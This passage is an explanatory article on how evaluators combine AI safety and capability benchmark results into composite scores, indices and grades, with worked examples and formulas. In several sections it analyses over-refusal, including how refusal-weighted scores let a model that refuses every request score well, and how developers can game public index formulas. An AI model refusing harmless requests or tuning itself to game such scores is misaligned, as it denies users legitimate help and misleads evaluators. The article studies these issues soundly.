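# Combining safety and capability results into one AI score, and the incentives this creates

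## Turning many test results into one score

A composite AI score is a single number, grade or rank that an evaluator computes from several test results for the same model. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, go through dozens of tests around the time of their release. These tests measure such things as how well a model writes software or answers science questions, and whether it will help someone who wants to build a weapon. Few readers have time for all the results, so benchmarking companies, campaign groups, academics and sometimes developers condense them. A published score or grade built from several metrics is called an index, and a published ranking of models, by a score or by votes, is called a leaderboard. The aggregation rule is the formula or procedure that turns the metrics into a score or ranking, and it determines how much a safety failure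 lowers a model's score or rank.

A safety metric measures harm or its prevention. A typical one comes from HarmBench. In the version on Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the tester gives a model 400 harmful requests, on subjects such as cybercrime and biological harm, and a classifier judges each reply safe or unsafe. The metric is the share of safe replies. A capability metric measures how well a model does useful or difficult tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, consists of 66 tasks that a model must carry out by typing commands into a computer, and an automatic check passes or fails each attempt. It is one of nine tests in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

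Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, is hard to classify as either safety or capability. XSTest measures it with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists the test under safety, although over-refusal makes a model less useful.

Readers want different things from a combined score. Buyers want to know which model to use, and Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) offers them a safety score for that purpose. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades companies instead of models in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index's page lists the newspapers that covered earlier editions and advises each company on how to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) turns test results into grade bands for regulators to use as evidence under the European Union's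 code of practice for AI developers. Developers quote results too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) presents the company Reflection's first open-weight model, which anyone can download, and the abstract ends by reporting that Beam refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

The standard manual for building such totals is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre, which covers indices that rank countries on things like competitiveness. It has ten steps, including checks on missing data and robustness. An AI score requires at least choosing the metrics, normalising them, weighting them, combining them, and turning the total into a rank or grade, in that order.

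### Choosing metrics and fixing their direction

Before an evaluator adds test results together, the results must all point in the same direction. On the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the testing company Gray Swan publishes how well models withstand attack, lower is better. Its figure for chemical weapons is the chance that one attack attempt breaks a model's safeguards. This is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. To add these figures to a total in which higher is better, an evaluator has to subtract them from 100. The scores become 98.6 and 94.3, which makes a fourfold difference in failures look small.

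Capability has no settled direction either. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks, observe that GPT-5 beats the much older GPT-2 on coherence and knowledge, and that an evaluator may still judge it worse on safety, because it can help with a weapon design that is beyond GPT-2. The European dashboard builds this thought into its formula,

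$$\text{score}(w) = s^{1-w}(100-c)^{w},$$

where $s$ is safety, $c$ is capability and the user sets $w$ between 0 and 1. Whenever $w$ is above 0, a higher $c$ lowers the score. The figure for $c$ comes from Artificial Analysis, whose customers read the very same number as a merit.

Even safety metrics can conflict. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) combined HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test refusal of harmful requests, with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal. With no scores reversed, the average correlation among the three was −0.18. Reversing one score made the composite more coherent in the statistical sense that its parts rose and fell together. But if every part now rises with a model's readiness to refuse, the composite presumably measures caution, and a model that refused everything would get the top score. To prevent this, Artificial Analysis counts compliance with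 harmless requests as well as refusal of harmful ones, so it has to accept parts that move in opposite directions.

### Putting metrics on one scale

Normalisation puts metrics with different units on a common scale before anyone combines them. Artificial Analysis' capability tests show the need: one yields an Elo rating (a number derived from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess) and several others a percentage of tasks passed. A common method is min-max normalisation, which turns a raw result $x$ into

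$$\frac{x-\min}{\max-\min},$$

so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. The minimum and maximum usually come from whichever models are in the pool. A model's score can therefore change although the model has not.

Suppose an evaluator tests three models, P, Q and R, on two metrics, normalises each metric by min-max and takes the unweighted average. The evaluator then adds a fourth model, S.

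| Model | Harmful requests refused | Tasks solved | Score among P, Q, R | Score once S joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Q | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| R | 70% | 30% | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| S | 20% | 40% | – | 0.17 |

Adding S puts Q ahead of P, even though S is worse than both on both metrics. Refusal rates among the first three models range from 70% to 90%, so Q's 80% scores 0.5. With S included, the range starts at 20%, and Q's 80% scores 60/70, or 0.86. P's refusal score stays at 1 because P is still at the top of the range.

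The reversal also shows up in the exchange rate, which is how much capability makes up for one point of lost safety under a given rule. Before S was added, a model that refused one percentage point fewer harmful requests had to solve 1.5 points more tasks to keep its score. Adding that one bad entrant reduced the requirement to 0.43 points, a drop of more than two thirds, even though the weights stayed the same.

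Evaluators use the method in this form. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do data science, gives the best model in each setting 1.0 and the worst 0.0. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report on a model for tabular data, takes its minimum and maximum over the set of models it evaluates. This probably does little harm in a one-off comparison, but it is a bigger problem for an index that adds new models every month.

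Fixed bounds remove the dependence on the pool of models. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes how BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, rescales each result between a low and a high score for the task. The low score can be what random guessing would earn, but a sensible high score is harder to find. Ranks are another option. Outliers do not distort ranks, but ranks discard the distances between models, so a narrow lead looks the same as a large one.

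Rescaling scores cannot make equal differences in score represent equal differences in harm. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-fail rates, and only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Under a plain pass rate, helping with a crude insult and helping with a nerve agent can each count as one failed item. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore shows how many test results changed, but not how much the harm changed.

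### Weights, and what can make up for what

A weight sets how much a metric counts in a total. The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements" and includes equal weights in this, since an evaluator who uses them by default has still decided that every metric is worth the same. Weighting metrics equally can also weight categories unequally, even if nobody intended it. If an index averages five capability metrics and two safety metrics, safety gets two sevenths of the total, about 29%. Artificial Analysis guards against this among its capability tests by giving each of four categories 25% and dividing that share among the category's tests. Overlap causes a related problem, since two metrics that measure nearly the same thing count it twice.

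A rule for combining results is compensatory if a good result on one metric can make up for a bad one on another. The standard example is a weighted average. Its exchange rate, the number of capability points that make up for one lost point of safety, is the safety weight divided by the capability weight. The rate is one if the weights are equal and two if safety weighs twice as much. A rule is non-compensatory if no other result can make up for certain bad ones. One example is a floor, a minimum safety result that a model must reach before its other results count.

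A heavier weight on safety lowers the score of a system that fails on it, but never guarantees that the system will rank below a safer one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose a system scores 1 on everything except one critical metric, where it scores 0. If that metric has a weight of 0.4, the system averages 0.6 and beats a rival that scores 0.5 on everything, although the rival is better on the critical metric. If the weight rises to 0.9, the flawed system averages 0.1, which still beats a rival that scores 0.05 on everything. The numbers are extreme because a proof needs only one case, and they don't show how often real rankings go wrong. The paper concludes that a composite score may rank systems that have already met a safety requirement, but cannot certify that they have met it.

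Some evaluators act on this worry. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether a model's advice suits the circumstances of the person asking, leaves harm out of its weighted total on the grounds that averaging it in would let fluency make up for unsafe advice. Its data lend this choice some support. Among the more capable of its 15 models, capability scores differ by more than a point while harm scores all lie between 2.6 and 3.1, so a model's capability score is a poor guide to its harm score.

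Converting the total to a grade loses more information. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic's 2.67 and OpenAI's 2.31 both became a C+ despite a gap of 0.36, while DeepSeek's 1.02 became a D and Alibaba Cloud's 0.98 a D−, although they were only 0.04 apart. Other grades are relative. On MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* page, a good grade indicates risk no higher than that of a reference group of accessible systems, but it doesn't show how safe that group is. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that whoever reports a result has a duty to keep as much detail as later users will need, because an aggregate can make quite different situations look identical.

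### Comparing models without weights

Two models can be ranked without weights if one Pareto-dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Anyone who accepts the metrics should accept that ranking, however they weigh safety against capability.

Dominance leaves most pairs of models unranked. If results on $k$ metrics were random and independent, with no ties, one of two models would dominate the other with probability $2^{1-k}$, which is 1/2 for two metrics and 1/256 for nine. Dominance is more common when metrics are positively correlated and rarer when they are negatively correlated. Even two safety benchmarks can conflict, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports a correlation of −0.56 between one such pair. Neither of the two leading models in late 2025 dominated the other. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter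 #66*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was strongest on nearly all general capability benchmarks but trailed other leading models on safety, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind on capability and first on safety.

The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier. Reflection says that Beam has the highest refusal rate on harmful requests among open-weight models on this frontier. But being on the frontier doesn't show that a model is safe. The single most capable model is always on it, however unsafe, because no other model is as capable.

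Three hypothetical models illustrate what still depends on the aggregation rule. The safety and capability scales both run from 0 to 1 with fixed endpoints, so adding another model doesn't change the existing scores.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Equal-weight mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

None of them dominates another, since capability falls and safety rises with each step down the table. If safety here is the share of harmful requests refused, A carries out half of such requests and C one in ten. A still has the highest equal-weight mean. It scores 0.24 higher than B on capability and 0.22 lower on safety, so with equal weights the gain slightly outweighs the loss. B or C comes first under other rules applied to the same six numbers.

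Developers read these tables as well. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt another of its indices in November 2026 to guard against gaming, raising the share based on private test data from 25% to 45%. Private data prevents developers from seeing the questions. But the formula is usually public, so a developer with limited staff and computing power can work out where an hour of work will raise the total most.

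The choice among A, B and C therefore affects which models companies build next, as well as which one a buyer picks today. Some evaluators defend the weighted average, which makes the exchange rate between safety and capability explicit. Others would give extra credit for balance, set a floor, count each metric's ranking of the models as a vote (within the limits set by Kenneth Arrow's theorem), or publish only a profile, which lists the separate results without a total. They disagree about whether a gain in capability should ever offset a safety failure and, if so, at what rate.

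## The case for a weighted average

A company that releases a general-purpose model accepts some harm in return for its usefulness, because it could rule out misuse only by giving nobody access. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of requests that bear on national security, starts from the observation that the same capabilities can threaten public safety and strengthen it. For instance, an explanation of a software flaw can help an engineer repair it or a criminal exploit it. Developers also face a trade-off during training. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that recent research shows gains in safety can reduce accuracy, and that no framework exists for managing such trade-offs.

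A weighted average is a crude way to make the tradeoff between safety and capability explicit. An evaluator who uses one has to state how much capability makes up for lost safety, and anyone who disagrees with the number can dispute it. When no number is set, a buyer who picks a model after looking at a refusal table and a coding table still applies some exchange rate, probably without knowing what it is, and so does an executive who approves a launch.

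### When harms and benefits add up

The average has a firmer basis than convenience if harms and benefits can be added together. Suppose that in a year users send a model $n_u$ useful requests and $n_h$ harmful ones. The model completes a share $C$ of the useful requests and refuses a share $S$ of the harmful ones. Each completed useful request does good worth $b$, and each harmful request that the model carries out does damage worth $h$. The net benefit is

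$$V = n_u b\,C - n_h h\,(1-S) = n_h h\,S + n_u b\,C - n_h h.$$

The last term is the same for every model, so ranking models by $V$ gives the same order as a weighted average of $S$ and $C$ with weights in the ratio $n_h h$ to $n_u b$. This ratio is the exchange rate between safety and capability. If users send one harmful request for every 1,000 useful ones, and a harmful success does 500 times as much damage as a useful one does good, half a point of capability makes up for one lost point of safety. If a harmful success does 5,000 times as much damage as a useful one does good, it takes five points. Nobody knows these quantities well, but disagreements about the weight would at least be about something definite.

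The derivation assumes that harms accumulate evenly, so that the hundredth failure is as bad as the first. This is roughly right for scam emails but wrong for chemical weapon instructions, where an attacker needs only one good answer and can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 0.1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of at least one success. At a 1% success rate, the chance is about 63%. Yet under equal weights, a fall in the refusal rate from 99.9% to 99% lowers a model's score by less than half a point.

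It also assumes that a failure does the same damage whatever the model's capability. Suppose instead that damage grows in proportion to capability, so that $h = kC$. Then

$$V = C\,\bigl[n_u b - n_h k\,(1-S)\bigr],$$

and extra capability makes the model worse whenever the bracket is negative. With one harmful request per 1,000 useful ones and $k$ at 5,000 times $b$, that happens to any model that carries out more than a fifth of harmful requests. A weighted average can't represent this, because it gives credit for capability at every level of safety. The argument from adding up is therefore good for frequent, limited harms and poor for rare, catastrophic ones, especially those that only a capable model can cause.

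### The exchange rate and the three models

Let $w$ be the safety weight and $1-w$ the capability weight, so that a model's score is $wS + (1-w)C$. If safety falls by $\Delta S$, the score stays level only if capability rises by a $\Delta C$ that satisfies

$$(1-w)\,\Delta C = w\,\Delta S, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\Delta C}{\Delta S} = \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

When safety has 75% of the weight, a gain of 3 capability points offsets the loss of one safety point. At 90% it takes 9 points, and the number stays finite for any weight below 100%.

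Of the three hypothetical models, A (capability 0.98, safety 0.50) narrowly beat B (0.74 and 0.72) at equal weights. B is 0.22 ahead on safety and 0.24 behind on capability, so the two tie when the safety weight $w$ satisfies $0.22w = 0.24(1-w)$. This gives $w = 0.24/0.46$, or about 0.522, where the exchange rate is 1.09. Model C (0.50 and 0.90) passes B at a safety weight of about 0.571, where the rate is 1.33.

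| Safety weight | Exchange rate | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.740 | 0.730 | 0.700 | A |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.716 | 0.729 | 0.720 | B |
| 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.692 | 0.728 | 0.740 | C |

Shifting the weight across a ten-point range is enough to put each model first at some point. The ranking is this sensitive because the models are close to one another by any even-handed standard. A critic could reasonably say that such a ranking is worth little, but the formula lets anyone work out in a minute the weights at which two models tie, and an evaluator can print those weights next to the ranking. Readers can then choose C if they think a point of safety is worth two of capability, or A if they think it is worth less than one.

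B is closer to never ranking first than the table suggests. The point halfway between A and C has capability 0.74 and safety 0.70. B has the same capability, and its safety is only 0.02 higher. If B's safety were 0.69, no weights would put it first, even though neither A nor C would dominate it. A model can come first under a weighted average only if it lies on or above the straight lines joining its rivals, so a moderately good all-rounder can lose to one specialist or another at every possible weight.

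### A mean weighted towards refusal

Trading one result against another is easiest to defend inside a safety score, since a test of refusal alone would rank a model that refuses everything first. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index guards against this. It launched on 1 December 2026 with 56 models and combines five evaluations. Four are the company's versions of public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own test of whether refusals hold when a user applies common techniques for getting round them.

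FORTRESS is one test that measures both errors. Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, had experts write 500 adversarial prompts, each with its own rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the reply. They paired each prompt with a harmless counterpart and used a panel of language models as judges. A model that refuses both prompts in a pair is reacting to the subject rather than the intent. Scale AI used the same design when it trained NVIDIA's open Nemotron models to resist misuse. According to its *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), every new test has one half that the model should decline and a similar half that it should complete.

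The Safety Index score is a mean of refusal and compliance rates, with more weight on refusal. Artificial Analysis justifies this weighting by the kind of harms the index covers. It limited the first version to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, such as child abuse and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Wrongly answering a request in these areas could do grave damage, while wrongly refusing one usually means that a user is irritated and has to try again.

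An evaluator has plenty of room to favour refusal before the original problem returns. If $R$ is the refusal rate on harmful requests, $K$ the compliance rate on harmless ones and $v$ the weight on refusal, the score is $vR + (1-v)K$, and a model that refuses everything scores $v$. Reflection's model Beam, for comparison, has reported rates of 88.9% for refusal and 81.5% for compliance. With two thirds of the weight on refusal, Beam would score 86% and blanket refusal 67%. Blanket refusal overtakes Beam only when the weight on refusal passes about 88%, where one point of refusal counts as much as more than seven points of compliance.

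However, a model that can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one does best under this rule by refusing every time, and it still scores 67 out of 100. At this weight, 67 is not a respectable result, because a model can get it without any judgement.

How acceptable the trade is also depends on which harms are included. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response there is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. This narrow scope may be prudent, since a weighted mean of refusal and compliance makes more sense when each request has a right answer than it would for a question about a contested election. However, firms with an interest in the results helped to set the scope. The company relied on industry partners to identify the harms of most concern, and its partners on the accompanying risk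 taxonomy include NVIDIA and Reflection, which release their own models.

Testing conditions also affect the scores. The company tests closed models through their developers' online services, which may place separate classifiers around a model, and runs open-weight models locally without them. This is meant to reproduce what a motivated attacker would face, and the comparison is fair for that purpose. But a closed model's score can include refusals that come from a classifier, and these would disappear if the model leaked without it.

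None of this establishes how much weight capability should get relative to safety. The compliance half of the score measures whether a model tries to answer harmless requests, and a weak model can do that every time. Artificial Analysis charts the Safety Index against its separate Intelligence Index without combining them, so buyers decide for themselves how to weigh the two.

### The weights of a capability index

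The Intelligence Index, now in its fifth version, is a weighted average in the purest form, and Artificial Analysis publishes every weight.

| Category | Test | What a model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office tasks that end in files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Automate work across business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions from long documents | 5% |
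| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks through typed commands | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out research tasks through typed commands | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Recall facts | 10% |
| | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoid inventing facts | 5% |
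| | HLE-Diamond | Answer hard expert questions | 10% |

When the company launched this version on 27 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50 and the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46, although Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights.

One of the ten components is close to a safety metric. AA-Omniscience tests models on 3,000 factual questions, and 5% of the index depends on one minus the hallucination rate. In the original version of the test, that rate was the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model failed to answer correctly, so declining to answer lowered it. Under that definition, a model that knows half the answers and declines the rest earns 5 of the 10 points for accuracy and all 5 for non-hallucination. If it guesses instead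 and gets a fifth of its guesses right, it earns 6 points for accuracy but none for non-hallucination, because every remaining failure is a wrong answer. Guessing lowers its total from 10 points to 6, a larger difference than the gap between first and third place at the launch.

This is a good argument for weighting. A test of accuracy alone would reward every lucky guess, and the extra component gives some credit for "I don't know". The combined score has the same weakness as the refusal-weighted mean, since a model that declined all 3,000 questions would still get 5 of the 15 points. But because accuracy is worth 10 points, declining everything is a poor strategy for any model that knows much.

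Some of the tests also contain vetoes on individual tasks. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task in which the model violates a guardrail, even if it finishes the job, and FrontierCode 2.0 gives zero to any code change that fails a blocking check. Averaging turns these vetoes into ordinary deductions from the overall score. AutomationBench-AA has 5% of the weight, so a model that broke a guardrail in every task would lose at most 5 points overall and could make them up in coding or physics.

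### Averaging one safety failing against another

The Future of Life Institute also uses an average, but to grade the conduct of companies. Its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (six indicators), current harms (nine), information sharing (ten), safety frameworks (four), existential safety (four), and governance and accountability (four). The existential safety domain covers a company's preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities, including its strategy, internal monitoring and research.

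Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and from a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains assigned to them, judging against absolute standards. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight to get the total. It used the American university scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F.

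Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, although it got a D+ in existential safety. The last column below shows what each company's overall grade would be if it were the company's worst domain grade.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Best domain | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B− | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
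| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D− | F |

Anthropic's overall C+ combines grades as different as a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety. A company with middling grades in every domain could also get a C+. Letter grades on this scale round down (xAI's 0.65 is an F, although a D− begins at 0.7), so Anthropic's D+ means a score of at least 1.3 and below 1.7. If Anthropic had failed completely to prepare for existential risks, the gravest in the index, and had scored zero in that domain, its overall score would have been about 2.4. It would still have received a C+ and ranked first.

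The worst-domain rule corrects this but creates other problems. Existential safety is the lowest grade, or ties for the lowest, at all nine companies, so four of the 37 indicators determine every result. Meta and Mistral receive the same F, although Meta's average is four times as high. Meta could also raise its other five domains to an A without changing its overall grade.

Taking the lowest domain score is also more vulnerable to grading error than averaging. Suppose each domain score contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, about the distance between neighbouring grades. Averaging six domains cuts that standard deviation to 0.12. If a company had equal true scores in all six, taking the lowest would select the domain with the most negative error, and the company would score about 0.38 too low on average. Expert grades surely contain some error, since reviewers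 saw different domains and weighted the indicators differently.

These points support an average if the six domains are imperfect signs of one underlying quality, such as how seriously a company takes safety. The results give some support to this view, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hold the top three places, in some order or tied, in every domain. The points are weaker if each domain covers a separate way for things to go wrong. For example, publishing the instructions that a company gives its chatbot does nothing to keep a future system under control. The average is the better guide to which company is trying hardest, but the D+ is more informative about whether any company is ready for the systems it intends to build. The panel called the industry's efforts in that domain "entirely inadequate."

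The index barely takes capability into account. The institute used Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, to help decide which companies to grade, but companies earn no points for more capable models. The index does let better safety practice in one area offset a failing in another. The argument from use doesn't apply here, because users gain nothing from a company's poor preparation for extreme risks, even if its disclosure is good. An equal-weight average of safety domains must instead be justified by the argument that the domains are noisy signs of one quality, or by a judgement that they matter equally.

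The freedom given to reviewers weakens the claim that an average makes its trade-offs visible. The six domains have public weights of one sixth each, but each reviewer decides how to weight the indicators within a domain, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. If reviewers weighted indicators equally, each of the four in existential safety would count for about 4.2% of the total, and each of the ten in information sharing for about 1.7%. One of those ten is whether a company answered the institute's own survey.

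The consequences are clearest in the current harms domain, which puts refusal benchmarks beside indicators on privacy, safety incidents and military use. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians, yet the company received a B−, the highest grade in the domain. Perhaps the panel thought the evidence of a link was weak, or that the benchmark results outweighed it. Outsiders can't tell, because no published number shows how the reported link affected the grade. Discretion does have an advantage, since an expert can treat one appalling incident as disqualifying, while a fixed formula would dilute it in the average. But the Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping the grades consistent.

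### Nominal and effective weight

A published weight can mislead even when it is exact. The difference between the scores of two models $i$ and $j$ is

$$w\,(S_i - S_j) + (1-w)\,(C_i - C_j).$$

If all the models have nearly the same capability, the second term is close to zero and safety determines the ranking, whatever $w$ is. A metric's effective weight therefore depends on both its nominal weight, which is the number given in the methodology, and how widely the models differ on that metric. One simple way to calculate it is to multiply each metric's nominal weight by the spread of its scores, then divide by the sum of these products.

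Suppose ten leading models have capability scores that span 0.06 and safety scores that span 0.35. With equal nominal weights, capability can separate two models by at most 0.03 and safety by as much as 0.175, so the effective weight of safety is $0.35/0.41$, or about 85%. A model that trails another by more than 0.06 on safety will score lower overall, even if it is the most capable of the ten and the other is the least. For the two metrics to have equal influence, the evaluator would have to cut the nominal weight of safety to about 15%.

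Capability scores are often bunched together. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the top systems' scores were so close that the test barely separated them. An evaluator who averages old capability tests with newer safety tests may therefore unintentionally let safety determine the ranking. Replacing the old tests restores some of capability's influence. When Artificial Analysis dropped three tests and added two for the fifth version of its Intelligence Index, the lead of the best closed model over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. In an average of that index and a safety score, capability would have gained influence with no change in the nominal weights.

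An effective weight of 85% on safety helps a reader who wants safety to decide only if the spread in safety scores reflects real differences between models. Ulurmak and Kurban note that organisations test safety with different attack methods, numbers of attempts and judges. Their own panel of ten models draws on developers' documents, public safety reports and independent evaluations, and they treat its results as descriptive and useful for forming hypotheses. In a panel like that, one model may look safer because its developer reported results for a single attack attempt while another reported results for a hundred. If an evaluator fills gaps in the safety columns with estimates, those estimates also get the large effective weight. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that capability, behaviour under attack and company disclosure should stay separate. A defender of averaging can accept this for evidence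 gathered from such different sources and still average results from tests run on every model under the same conditions.

Equal weights can give safety less influence on a ranking than capability when safety scores vary less. The more capable models in *HEARSAYBENCH* differed less on harm than on capability, so an equal-weight average of the two would have ranked them mostly by capability.

The AI Safety Index contains a milder case of this. Its six domains have equal nominal weights of about 17%, but the nine companies' grades in existential safety range only from F to D+, a spread of 1.3 points, while those in governance range from F to B, a spread of 3 points. Measured by the standard deviation of the published letter grades, existential safety has an effective weight of about 11% and governance about 19%. The domain in which the industry does worst therefore has the least influence on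 the ranking, because the companies' grades in it are so close together, though the low grades still reduce every company's total.

Min-max normalisation stretches every metric to run from 0 to 1, which brings the effective weights back into line with the nominal ones but changes the exchange rate between metrics. In the imagined panel of ten, 0.06 of capability now counts for as much as 0.35 of safety. With equal weights, a model could make up for one lost point of safety with only 0.17 points of capability, where on the original scales it needed a full point. Stretching also magnifies noise, because a capability gap of 0.01, which might be chance, becomes 0.17 on the new scale. When metrics differ in spread, an evaluator can keep either the exchange rate or each metric's influence on the ranking at its stated value, but not both. Since the weighted average is supposed to show how much capability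 makes up for a loss of safety, keeping the exchange rate matters more. That means using fixed scales and publishing the effective weights beside the nominal ones.

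## The case for rewarding balance

Under a weighted average, a given loss of safety lowers the score by the same amount however safe the model was before. With equal weights, a model whose refusal rate on harmful requests falls from 90% to 80% needs ten more points of capability to keep its score, and so does a model that falls from 20% to 10%. An evaluator might reasonably accept the first trade and reject the second. A score that rewards balance can reflect this difference. It is partly compensatory, meaning that capability can still make up for lost safety, but each lost point takes more capability to offset as safety falls, and a developer gains most by improving whichever metric is weaker.

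### From the average to the minimum

Many such scores are generalised means. For safety $S$ and capability $C$, the generalised mean with exponent $p$ is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{S^p + C^p}{2}\right)^{1/p}.$$

When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, $\sqrt{SC}$. At $p=-1$ it is the harmonic mean, $2SC/(S+C)$, and as $p$ falls without limit it approaches the smaller of the two results. The exchange rate is

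$$\frac{\Delta C}{\Delta S} = \left(\frac{C}{S}\right)^{1-p},$$

so $p$ works like a dial that runs from full compensation to none. At 1 the rate is always one. Below 1 it rises as safety falls behind capability, and it rises faster the lower $p$ is. Above 1 the effect reverses, and the rule favours lopsided models.

The table applies this to the three hypothetical models: A (capability 0.98, safety 0.50), B (0.74 and 0.72) and C (0.50 and 0.90). The last column shows how many capability points A would need to gain to make up for losing one point of safety.

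| Rule | $p$ | A | B | C | Exchange rate at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square | 2 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Square-root mean | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 1.40 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.96 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 3.84 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 | no amount is enough |

B ranks first once $p$ falls below about 0.75, so a small change to the rule is enough. Rules that reward balance can also rank an all-rounder first when no weighted average would. If B's safety were 0.69, for example, no weights would put it first, but its geometric mean would still be 0.71, just ahead of A's 0.70.

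Rewarding balance can rank a less safe system above a safer one. A refuses half of harmful requests and C refuses nine in ten, yet A beats C in every row except the last, where they tie. The rules penalize C's weakness in capability as severely as A's weakness in safety. An evaluator can give safety more influence in the geometric mean by using $S^w C^{1-w}$, where $w$ is the safety weight. This multiplies the exchange rate by $w/(1-w)$. C then comes first when $w$ passes about 0.64, compared with 0.57 in the weighted average.

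The protection this kind of rule gives also depends on where the evaluator applies it. *Language2Drive* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether driving models follow instructions, combines three groups of language scores with a square-root mean, which favours balance but keeps partial credit. For scores of 1 and 0, the square-root mean is 0.25, while the geometric mean is 0. But in one of the benchmark's two tracks, the driving component is a plain average of safety and driving performance. A model can therefore offset unsafe driving with better driving performance at a constant rate, and the paper acknowledges that this component does not act as a hard safety veto.

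### Harm that grows with capability

The geometric mean has a justification of the same kind as the weighted average. It starts from the earlier formula for net benefit when the damage from a harmful success grows in proportion to capability, $V = C\,[n_u b - n_h k\,(1-S)]$. Suppose that a model which refused nothing would do exactly as much harm as good, so that $n_h k = n_u b$. Then

$$V = n_u b\,C S,$$

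and ranking models by net benefit gives the same order as ranking them by the geometric mean. The trade-off grows dearer as safety falls because each extra point of capability also makes the remaining failures worse.

The assumption about a model that refuses nothing matters a great deal. With one harmful request per 1,000 useful ones, it requires $k$ to be 1,000 times $b$. If $k$ is 5,000 times $b$, the formula becomes

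$$V = 5\,n_u b\,C\,(S - 0.8).$$

This formula still multiplies safety by capability, but it now measures safety from 0.8 instead of from zero. A and B would do net harm, and only C would be worth releasing.

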